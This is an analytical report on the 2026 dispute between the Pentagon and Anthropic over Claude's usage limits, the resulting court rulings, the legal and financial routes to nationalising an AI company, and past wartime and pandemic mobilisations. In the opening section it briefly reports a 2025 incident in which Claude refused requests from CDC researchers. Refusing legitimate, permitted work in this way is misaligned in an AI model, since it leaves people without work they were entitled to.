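The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide how the military uses a weapon or tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. The argument is serious, despite the insults that came with it. Voters can remove a president and Congress can prohibit a weapon, but neither voters nor Congress choose Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own prohibitions to those in the law, commanders would have to check many contracts before an operation, and a phrase like "mass surveillance" might mean something different in each.

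Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. There might be no time for such a call during an attack.

The Pentagon also argued that it couldn't rely on Claude. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. The government dropped most of that claim in court, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Officials then argued that the company might secretly alter a future version before delivering it. They cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and said that an Anthropic executive had questioned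 Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon did not think it could solve the problem just by declining to buy Claude, because other contractors build the model into their own products. Michael was still making this point in November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying on CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited "weapons development", which is most of what the Pentagon's contractors do. However, RedState's report on the litigation lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

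Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what the model could do, not doubts about the Pentagon's judgement. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". This is his best answer to the demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. Officials may lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, and a model that can combine them for millions of people could produce something Congress never considered when it made each record available. The Pentagon could still reply that Congress should change the law, because a software contract is a poor way to set privacy rules for a whole country.

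Amodei also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer weakens the argument about vetoes, because a company that is willing to leave can't stop the military from doing anything unless nobody else can do the work. The Pentagon's argument is therefore a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to blacklist Anthropic or force it to sell.

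### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California and the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's directive. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran).

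On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 is about covert acts by hostile parties and doesn't apply to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She rejected the claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

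The timing counted heavily against the government. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as "hostile", Michael sent Amodei draft terms with the message "I think we are very close here". That is the closest the two sides are known to have come to a settlement.

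The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was manipulating how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. He added that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA did require malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

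The two rulings are compatible as readings of the statutes, because one law uses the word "adversary" and the other uses "any person", but they are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the speech and the government's action, and concluded that Hegseth was responding to the failed negotiations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls the findings inconsistent.

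The majority's reasoning also does not fully fit the dispute. The limits that Anthropic refused to drop were promises in a contract, while Katsas relied on what the company trains into the model. The refusals at the CDC involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority responds that the company could still train its limits into a later version, and judges usually defer to the military's predictions about such risks.

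On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). By early December, the court had not announced a decision and the parties had not announced a settlement. The second designation remained in place, as did Lin's injunction against the first.

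### Altman, Karp, Congress and former officials

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the morning of the deadline that he didn't think the Pentagon should be threatening AI companies with the Act. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement respected limits much like Anthropic's, but it allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and OpenAI's technical safeguards to enforce the limits. Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Altman also opposed the designation of Anthropic, although OpenAI stood to gain from it.

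Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, was much less sympathetic. In early March he warned that if Silicon Valley both took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the government would nationalise its technology. Palantir had a commercial interest in the dispute, since its products had brought Claude to military users and it would have to replace the model. Still, Karp was predicting politics more than defending Hegseth, and a company that the public dislikes has fewer allies when it refuses the government.

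Criticism in Congress was mostly about Hegseth's methods. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the Pentagon fighting a strategic supplier in public. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of bullying an American company. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate's defence committees privately urged the two sides to reach an agreement, but neither this nor the public criticism changed the outcome.

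In October, seventeen former officials, including the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, also sided with Anthropic in a court brief supporting a rehearing (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before finding reasons for it, and warned that developers would hesitate to build safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world.

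### Compulsion to remove a safeguard

Hegseth threatened to use the Act to remove limits on the military's use of AI that Anthropic had set partly because it thought its model was unsafe for those uses. This is a reason to doubt that emergency powers will make AI safer, since the officials who hold them may see a developer's caution as the problem. The threat also did little to address the fear of losing the AI race, because the dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a model it already had.

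Hegseth's two threats were also in tension, since invoking the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that the company endangered it. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Trump similarly wrote that the country didn't need Anthropic's technology, then threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company help during the phase-out.

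A supplier can be both essential and a security risk, because an army that depends on a single supplier has the most to fear from that supplier's refusal. A phase-out period is also normal when a large organisation replaces software. But Hegseth had said that he had plenty of other vendors, so it is hard to see why Anthropic was essential. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, which makes it hard to believe that officials saw the company as a likely saboteur. The D.C. Circuit gave this continued cooperation less weight because the court considered it limited.

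No court has decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits, because Hegseth never gave an order under it. Lin mentioned the threat only as evidence of the government's motives. The designation cases concern the government's power to stop buying a product, so a final victory for either side would do little to settle whether the government can compel a sale.

The dispute is also weak evidence about whether such threats work. Anthropic held out, but it had other customers, and a court order blocked most of the damage within a month. It told Lin that without the order it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. In November it listed its shares at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have accepted the Pentagon's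 terms before the deadline, and the public might never have heard about the threat.

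## What would it take in law and money to nationalise an AI company?

Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply its model, but not to take over the company, which would be much harder. A president has no general power to seize a business, so he would need an existing statute that allows it, a new one from Congress, or owners willing to sell. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills.

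### Truman and the steel mills

In the winter of 1951–52 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies couldn't agree on wages. A federal board recommended a raise, the companies refused to pay it unless the government let them charge more for steel, and the union called a strike for 9 April. The United States was fighting in Korea, and President Truman feared that a strike would leave its troops short of weapons. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. Little changed inside the mills, because the company presidents stayed on as managers for the government and the workers stayed on the job.

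Truman could have tried three statutes instead. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but the union had already waited longer than that at his request. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him take over a plant that failed to fill an order for the armed forces, but the government hadn't placed orders under it. Title II of the Defense Production Act let him requisition property, but his lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman relied on the Constitution alone, claiming the power as chief executive and commander-in-chief.

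The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 votes to 3 on 2 June, 55 days after the order. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The three dissenters thought a president could keep production going in an emergency until Congress decided what to do. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

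Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion has influenced later courts more than Black's. He sorted a president's actions by what Congress had said about them:

- If Congress has approved the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither approved nor forbidden it, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on circumstances.
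- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can use only the powers that the Constitution gives to him and not to Congress.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already set out ways to deal with such a crisis and Truman had followed none of them.

An order to seize OpenAI would probably fall into the same category. Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the law it kept lets the government compel companies to fill its orders but not take ownership of them. The president's lawyers could reply that Congress has said nothing about frontier AI, which would put the order in the zone of twilight, where judges can be generous to the president. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let a president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress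 had accepted similar settlements for many years. But Congress has not similarly accepted takeovers of technology companies.

A court might also rule too late. Sawyer could hand back a steel mill in roughly the condition he found it, but officials who entered an AI company could copy its model weights long before a judge ruled. The judge could order them to delete the copy, but nobody outside the government could easily check that they had. *Youngstown* is therefore a better guide to whether a president could keep an AI company than to whether he could obtain its weights.

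### Other legal routes

| Route | What the state could get | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New act of Congress | The whole company or any part of it | Votes in both chambers, and compensation |
| Eminent domain | Whatever property a statute covers | A statute, a public use and compensation |
| Selective Service Act | Possession of a plant, to make military goods | A company that fails to fill a military order |
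| Emergency economic powers | A freeze on foreign-held property | A foreign threat and a foreign interest |
| Invention secrecy | Secrecy about an invention | Usually a patent application |
| Rescue | Shares, often with control | A company that has run out of money |

Congress has by far the broadest power. It could turn every share in a developer into a claim for payment and let the president appoint a new board. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 using power Congress had given him. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but The Cairo Review describes it as an early sign of contingency planning rather than a plan to act. A law that singled out one company might be challenged as punishment without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Full compensation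 would greatly weaken that challenge.

Eminent domain is the state's power to take private property for public use. Officials need a statute to use it, and existing statutes mostly cover land, so they might let the government take the site of a data centre but not a running company. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. The government would therefore probably owe money even if it took only a copy of a model's weights and left the developer the original, since a secret loses value once someone else has it. The amount is very uncertain because frontier weights have no market price.

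The provision of the Selective Service Act that Truman chose not to use is still law, and it comes closest to giving the president a ready-made power to seize an AI company. If a developer refused a proper order for a military model, the president could claim that Congress had approved the seizure. But the provision applies to "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and a court might not accept that a model is either. It also covers only the plant of the company that refused, and AI developers rent much of their computing power from other companies.

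The president's emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, he can freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. OpenAI's latest investors include SoftBank of Japan and a group from the United Arab Emirates, so he could perhaps freeze their shares. But a freeze doesn't transfer ownership. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from the foreigners involved.

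Export controls are more useful to a government that wants to stop a product. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used an export control to restrict Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The government therefore took two frontier models off the market for a time without owning any shares in the company.

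The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the weakest of these routes. It lets the government forbid an inventor from publishing or patenting an invention if disclosing it could harm national security, and the inventor can claim compensation. Several thousand of these secrecy orders are in force. But most begin with a patent application, and a developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets doesn't need to file one.

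### Buying a company that is failing

Since 1952, Washington has usually taken over large companies only when they were about to collapse. In July 2008 Congress gave a new regulator the power to take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulator did so that September. The Treasury promised to cover their losses and received the right to buy 79.9 per cent of each. Later that month the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of nearly 80 per cent in the company.

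The US Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors and owned about 61 per cent of it after its 2009 bankruptcy. The White House forced out the chief executive but left most decisions about cars to the new managers. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2013, having lost about $11 billion on the bailout.

A rescue is cheaper than a forced purchase because the old owners' shares are worth so little by then. AIG's largest shareholder sued over the terms, and in 2015 a federal judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares. But he awarded no damages, because the shareholders would have got nothing in a bankruptcy. An appeals court later threw out the finding about the shares because the shareholder had no standing to sue over them.

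It would be harder to repeat these rescues for an AI company. Congress has since barred the Federal Reserve from lending to a single failing firm, and the Treasury's power to make new commitments from the 2008 rescue fund ended in 2010. Title III of the Defense Production Act still allows loans, but the Congressional Research Service notes that its fund can carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, $750 million would cover about five days of losses, although part of the loss was pay in shares rather than cash. Congress would almost certainly have to approve more money.

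Some supporters of public ownership are waiting for such a moment. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers bail out the industry, they should get the companies in return rather than repeat the mistakes of 2008. Schneier and Sanders take a similar view in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026).

So far investors haven't rejected OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI has struggled to complete its current funding round and has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, but it had already raised $122 billion this year. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November in a listing that WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) called the biggest in history.

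### The price of a healthy company

If it were not rescuing the company, the government would have to pay what the company is worth. Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In September 2026 OpenAI sought to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is about 46 times the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for its Defense Production Act work in the 2027 financial year.

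Investors have since become less keen. In early November OpenAI closed the first part of the round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The table shows how much the answer depends on the date. Its first row uses the valuation from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which excludes that month's new investment.

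| Company and date | Value | Multiple of the $30.4 billion request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $730 billion | 24 |
| OpenAI, sought in September 2026 | $1.4 trillion | 46 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 41 |
| Anthropic, offer price, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 49 |
| Anthropic, 1 December 2026 | $1.4 trillion | 46 |

Anthropic's value moved even faster than the table suggests. Its shares sold for $83 each in the offering and opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly made the company worth about $2 trillion. By 1 December it had lost about $600 billion of that. A court setting compensation would have to choose a valuation date, and that choice alone could change the amount by 20 times the Pentagon's request. The court would also have to decide how much of any fall came from fear of the takeover, since courts generally try to ignore changes in value that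 the taking has caused.

The Pentagon's request shows that the Act's programmes are far too small for a takeover, but it does not show what the country could afford. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is a little under a fifth of annual federal spending. The Treasury could borrow that much, and at an assumed interest rate of 4.5 per cent it would pay about $56 billion a year in interest. Taxpayers would own the company in return, and would lose heavily only if it lost value under state ownership. If its value halved, they would lose $625 billion.

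The government may also have to pay more than market value, because a buyer usually pays extra for control of a whole company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that a special class of stock will let the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay. A government that bought ordinary shares on the market could therefore own most of the company and still not run it. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no market price of its own, so Congress would have to separate it first or buy all of Alphabet.

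### Weights, rented chips and staff who can leave

Most of what the government would pay for isn't on the balance sheet. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Debuts on Nasdaq With Record Valuation of 1.5 Trillion USD*, Anthropic reported total assets of about $154 billion. That was roughly a tenth of its value at listing, and much of it was cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. The rest of the valuation reflected what investors expected its models and staff to earn.

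The computers AI developers use belong largely to other companies. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a rival developer, by some point in 2029. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

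If the state bought the company's shares, it would normally take on these bills and the right to use the chips. If it took only the weights, it would avoid the bills but need its own computers. It might get them by taking over data centres that serve many other customers and compensating their owners too.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and the government couldn't force them to stay if it nationalised the company. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

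The best-developed argument that nationalisation would defeat itself is about staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model. Success depends on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down, such as which odd experimental result to trust or who can fix a failing training run. The state can't requisition this knowledge, and the people who have it are often rich and committed to a cause, and have little financial reason to stay. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each but still hadn't caught up when Hallard wrote.

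Hallard then imagines the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic getting worse. The government first wins access to an existing model, but within three months competitors have better ones, so he calls this victory a "depreciating asset". The government then forces the company to retrain a newer model. Staff work less hard, a few senior researchers leave, and teams have to reorganise to cover for them. Investors begin to price in the risk of seizure, so the company can't raise the money it needs for its computing contracts. The government provides loan guarantees in return for board seats. By the time it has control, customers have left and other companies have the most advanced models.

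The financial part of this story hasn't held up well so far. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its conflicts with the government could reduce its revenue, and they still gave it more money than any company had raised in a stock market listing. Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year, whereas Hallard had assumed that the leading developers were far from profitable. But a court had blocked much of the government's campaign, and nobody had tried to take the company over. Investors might react very differently to a takeover attempt.

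### Using weights without their makers

The argument about tacit knowledge applies to making the next model. The current one works without the people who made it. Many businesses run openly published models on their own computers, and the Pentagon already runs Claude on systems that Anthropic can't access. A government that took the weights, the software to run them and enough chips would have a working system on the first day, and engineers at the cloud companies already know how to run such systems at scale.

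How long that system would stay useful depends on what it is used for. Hallard accepts that the military can manage with slightly older models for some purposes, but thinks that in cyberwarfare a small advantage matters a great deal. He put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026. If a takeover stopped all progress at the leading companies, a rival moving at its usual pace would catch up in about that time. If it stopped only one company, the others would carry on and the country would keep at least some of its lead.

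Hallard's argument is therefore strongest against a government that nationalises because it fears losing the AI race. A government that mainly fears AI itself might want to lock up a dangerous model or stop the next one, which wouldn't require enthusiastic researchers. But it would still need some researchers to find out what the model can do and how to control it, and in Hallard's scenario the safety researchers leave first.

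Hallard also doubts that the staff will keep their power, because developers are trying to automate their own research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it can't. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may fall apart under pressure, but one run by 15 executives and a great deal of software would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, which the government has decades of experience handling. Hallard thinks the state may wait until then. But waiting would mean letting private companies automate AI research first, which is one of the developments that officials who fear losing control of AI have most reason to fear.

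## What do wartime and pandemic mobilisations show?

The US government has directed private industry on a large scale in two world wars and a pandemic, and output usually rose. Supporters of state control can cite this record against predictions that a takeover of AI developers would be self-defeating. But the record includes only one lasting takeover of a whole industry, that of the railways in the First World War. In the later cases, private companies mostly kept running the work while the government paid for it, rationed materials and placed the orders.

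### The railways, 1917–1920

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the railway companies promised to run their lines as one national system and set up a Railroads' War Board to coordinate them. According to the magazine Financial History (2024), the backlog at eastern terminals was about 145,000 freight cars in February, before this voluntary effort began. The magazine reports that the number of loaded cars waiting at East Coast ports had fallen to 60,000 by July but was above 180,000 by early November, so cooperation had brought no lasting improvement.

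Dixon (1922) explains in *Railroads and Government* that each railway executive still dealt with his own customers. An executive who sent traffic over a rival's emptier line lost the revenue, and the law barred the companies from sharing it. The attorney general would not promise to overlook revenue sharing, according to *The Great Railroad War*, Railway Age's review of a history by Rudolph Daniels. Government departments added to the congestion by marking their own freight as urgent. At times more than 80 per cent of rail freight had priority, so the label meant very little.

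Dixon thought the railways might have coped with the traffic if Congress had suspended the antitrust laws. In December 1917, their federal regulator gave Congress the choice of suspending those laws or having the government take over the railways. But the companies also needed money. Workers wanted higher wages, regulators were slow to approve higher rates, and the government was urging investors to put their savings into war loans.

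President Wilson took over the railways on 26 December, using a power in a 1916 army funding law. His treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran them through a new Railroad Administration and filled its senior posts with experienced railway managers. Congress guaranteed each company an annual payment based on its average operating income over the previous three years, and promised to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty.

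The new managers could ignore company boundaries. They sent freight by the fastest route, even if the customer had requested another, and ran two companies' single tracks as one double-track line. They held each shipment until someone at the other end was ready to unload it. Financial History reports that a shortage of 148,000 freight cars in November 1917 had become a small surplus a year later, and that the railways carried more than 6.4 million soldiers. Better weather would have brought some improvement, since the first winter was exceptionally harsh, but the changes dealt directly with the causes of the congestion.

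Federal control was also expensive. Dixon attributed the first year's deficit of $200 million to the Administration raising wages from January 1918 but rates only from about July. In 1919 a Senate filibuster delayed a further $750 million, and strikes in the coal and steel industries cut the railways' earnings. Dixon put the final cost at $1.85 billion or more, including a guarantee of the companies' income for six months after they got their lines back. A later official estimate, reported in Time magazine, was about $1.66 billion, and the companies claimed a further $768 million for poor maintenance.

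These losses don't prove that private owners would have done better, since they would have faced the same rising wages and prices but without the government's credit. The guarantee was a more serious flaw, because a company received the same payment however well or badly its line ran. Dixon thought that five more years of it would have destroyed the efficiency of the individual lines.

McAdoo had asked for those five years to test unified control in peacetime, and the railway unions supported permanent nationalisation. The public wanted neither, and the companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920. In the Second World War the railways stayed private and moved more people and supplies with less congestion than in the First, according to Railway Age. This counts against takeovers, but less heavily because the companies faced fewer legal obstacles than in 1917. The law that returned the railways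 had also let them pool traffic with permission and given their regulator emergency powers.

### Rationing three metals

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942 and put Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, in charge. The Board could make any manufacturer accept war orders and requisition property (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). Nelson preferred to use these powers sparingly, and he let the army and navy go on buying their own weapons.

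Officials had begun by rationing materials much as the railways had rationed space. They gave each contract a priority rating, and a manufacturer had to finish higher-rated work first. But an official lost nothing by awarding the top rating, A-1, and contractors passed that rating on to their suppliers. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), so many contracts had it by November 1941 that officials split A-1 into ten grades, and they later added higher ones.

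Rated orders under the Defense Production Act could lose their value in the same way. The Pentagon issued more than two million of them between 2018 and 2024, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. A rated order for AI computing would not necessarily take priority over one for missiles unless officials gave it the rarer, higher rating.

The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, replaced the race for high ratings with fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium:

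1. The War Department, the navy and other agencies estimated how much of each metal their programmes needed.
2. The War Production Board compared the estimates with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. Each agency adjusted its programmes to fit its allotment, then divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed numbered shares to their suppliers, who used them like ration tickets to buy metal from the mills.

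The Board began with seven agencies and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). The agencies' estimates always exceeded supply. In one quarter they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, more than the mills could provide. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

An earlier scheme covered many more materials and required the Board to decide what each manufacturer could buy. It failed partly because the Board had too few staff. Under the new plan, officials could limit almost every weapons programme by controlling three metals, and could leave the details to people who knew more about them. But the plan came too late to prevent some of the worst waste. The armed forces had already ordered factories for which there would never be enough raw materials, and had converted locomotive plants to make tanks even though they would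 soon need locomotives.

### Car factories, government plants and a department store

One of Nelson's first orders stopped civilian car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February 1942. The industry employed more than 500,000 people and already made complicated machines in large numbers. During the war it produced more than half the country's aircraft engines, 80 per cent of its tanks and tank parts, and all the army's trucks. Gropman credits it with about a fifth of American war production.

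Converting old factories was not enough, and few companies wanted to pay for new ones that might be useless in peacetime. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency created in August 1940, took on that risk. It spent about $7 billion on plants and equipment, which it leased to private companies, often for a token rent and usually with an option to buy. By the end of the war it owned nearly all of the country's synthetic rubber capacity and more than half of its aluminium capacity.

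The government then sold most of the plants, sometimes very cheaply. US Steel paid about $47.5 million for a steelworks in Utah that had cost around $200 million to build. But ownership gave officials some power over the peacetime market. They sold aluminium plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, which ended Alcoa's monopoly. A government that built data centres and leased them to AI developers could later decide who got them, without owning a developer.

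The government also seized dozens of companies' plants during the war, mostly over labour disputes. The best-known case involved Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company whose chairman, Sewell Avery, defied an order to extend its union contract. The government seized the company in April 1944 to enforce that order, not to produce weapons, and soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office. It gave the company back within two weeks, seized parts of it again that December and kept them until October 1945. A trial judge ruled the second seizure unlawful, an appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court never settled the matter because the government had returned the property by then.

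### The dispute over who deserves the credit

American munitions production rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. The journalist Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 history influenced many later ones, credited much of this rise to the Controlled Materials Plan. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, because the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when officials were already starting to cut munitions production. They argue that output was slow to rise because factories take time to build, and that markets coordinated much of the effort. They compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush of 1849, which did not need a central plan.

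Their dates make it hard to argue that the plan caused the boom, but it could still have reduced waste. Officials evidently thought it was useful enough to bring back during the Korean War, when Time reported that it replaced another confused set of priorities.

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives most of the credit to business. It portrays industrialists such as William Knudsen of General Motors and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser as men who knew how to organise mass production and did best when officials left them alone. Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) emphasises the state, which paid for roughly two-thirds of the new industrial plant, ran some shipyards and arsenals itself, and closely supervised its contractors. Wilson argues that business leaders then used public relations to credit free enterprise with the victory.

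Herman makes a strong case that business knew how to run assembly lines, but Wilson has the better argument on whether business would have built them without the government. Even Robert Higgs, a libertarian economist, found that companies hesitated to invest in arms production in 1940 and 1941 until the government took over much of the risk through loans, tax concessions and contracts that covered their costs. Gropman notes that these contracts usually added a fee of about 5 per cent, which gave contractors a safe profit but little reason to save money.

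Higgs also disputes the popular belief that the war made Americans prosperous. Much of the measured growth consisted of weapons, which the government bought at prices not set by an ordinary market. Unemployment disappeared largely because the armed forces took in more people than had been out of work. On his account, the country produced an enormous quantity of arms by giving up other things, including new cars, which civilians could not buy at any price.

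Alexander Field, an economic historian, finds that American productivity grew more slowly during and just after the Second World War than before it. He measures total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the private economy outside farming, it grew by about 2.3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, but only 1.3 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. In manufacturing, it fell between 1941 and 1948.

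This seems to conflict with some famous successes. Early in the war, a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. Field accepts that workers learned quickly when they made the same thing many times. But manufacturers also had to switch to unfamiliar products, wait for missing materials and train new workers, and much of what people learned about making bombers or tanks was of little use after 1945.

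Field's figures are less exact than they look because they depend partly on how one values weapons, the problem Higgs identified. A country at war may also sensibly accept lower productivity in exchange for more tanks. The dispute matters for AI because a government that fears losing the race would want better models as well as more of them. Field's results give it no reason to expect mobilisation to speed up innovation across the industry, and some reason to fear a slowdown.

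### Ventilators and vaccines

On 27 March 2020, President Trump ordered his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors build ventilators. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts the contract that followed in April at $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. General Motors and its partner, the ventilator maker Ventec, announced at the start of September that they had delivered all 30,000 to the national stockpile.

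The order is less impressive as an example of compulsion because General Motors had begun preparing to build ventilators with Ventec before Trump acted, and Ventec already had a working design. The Act may have helped them get parts ahead of other buyers. By the time they finished, hospitals needed far fewer ventilators than officials had feared in March, and the health department cut short some of its contracts with other manufacturers.

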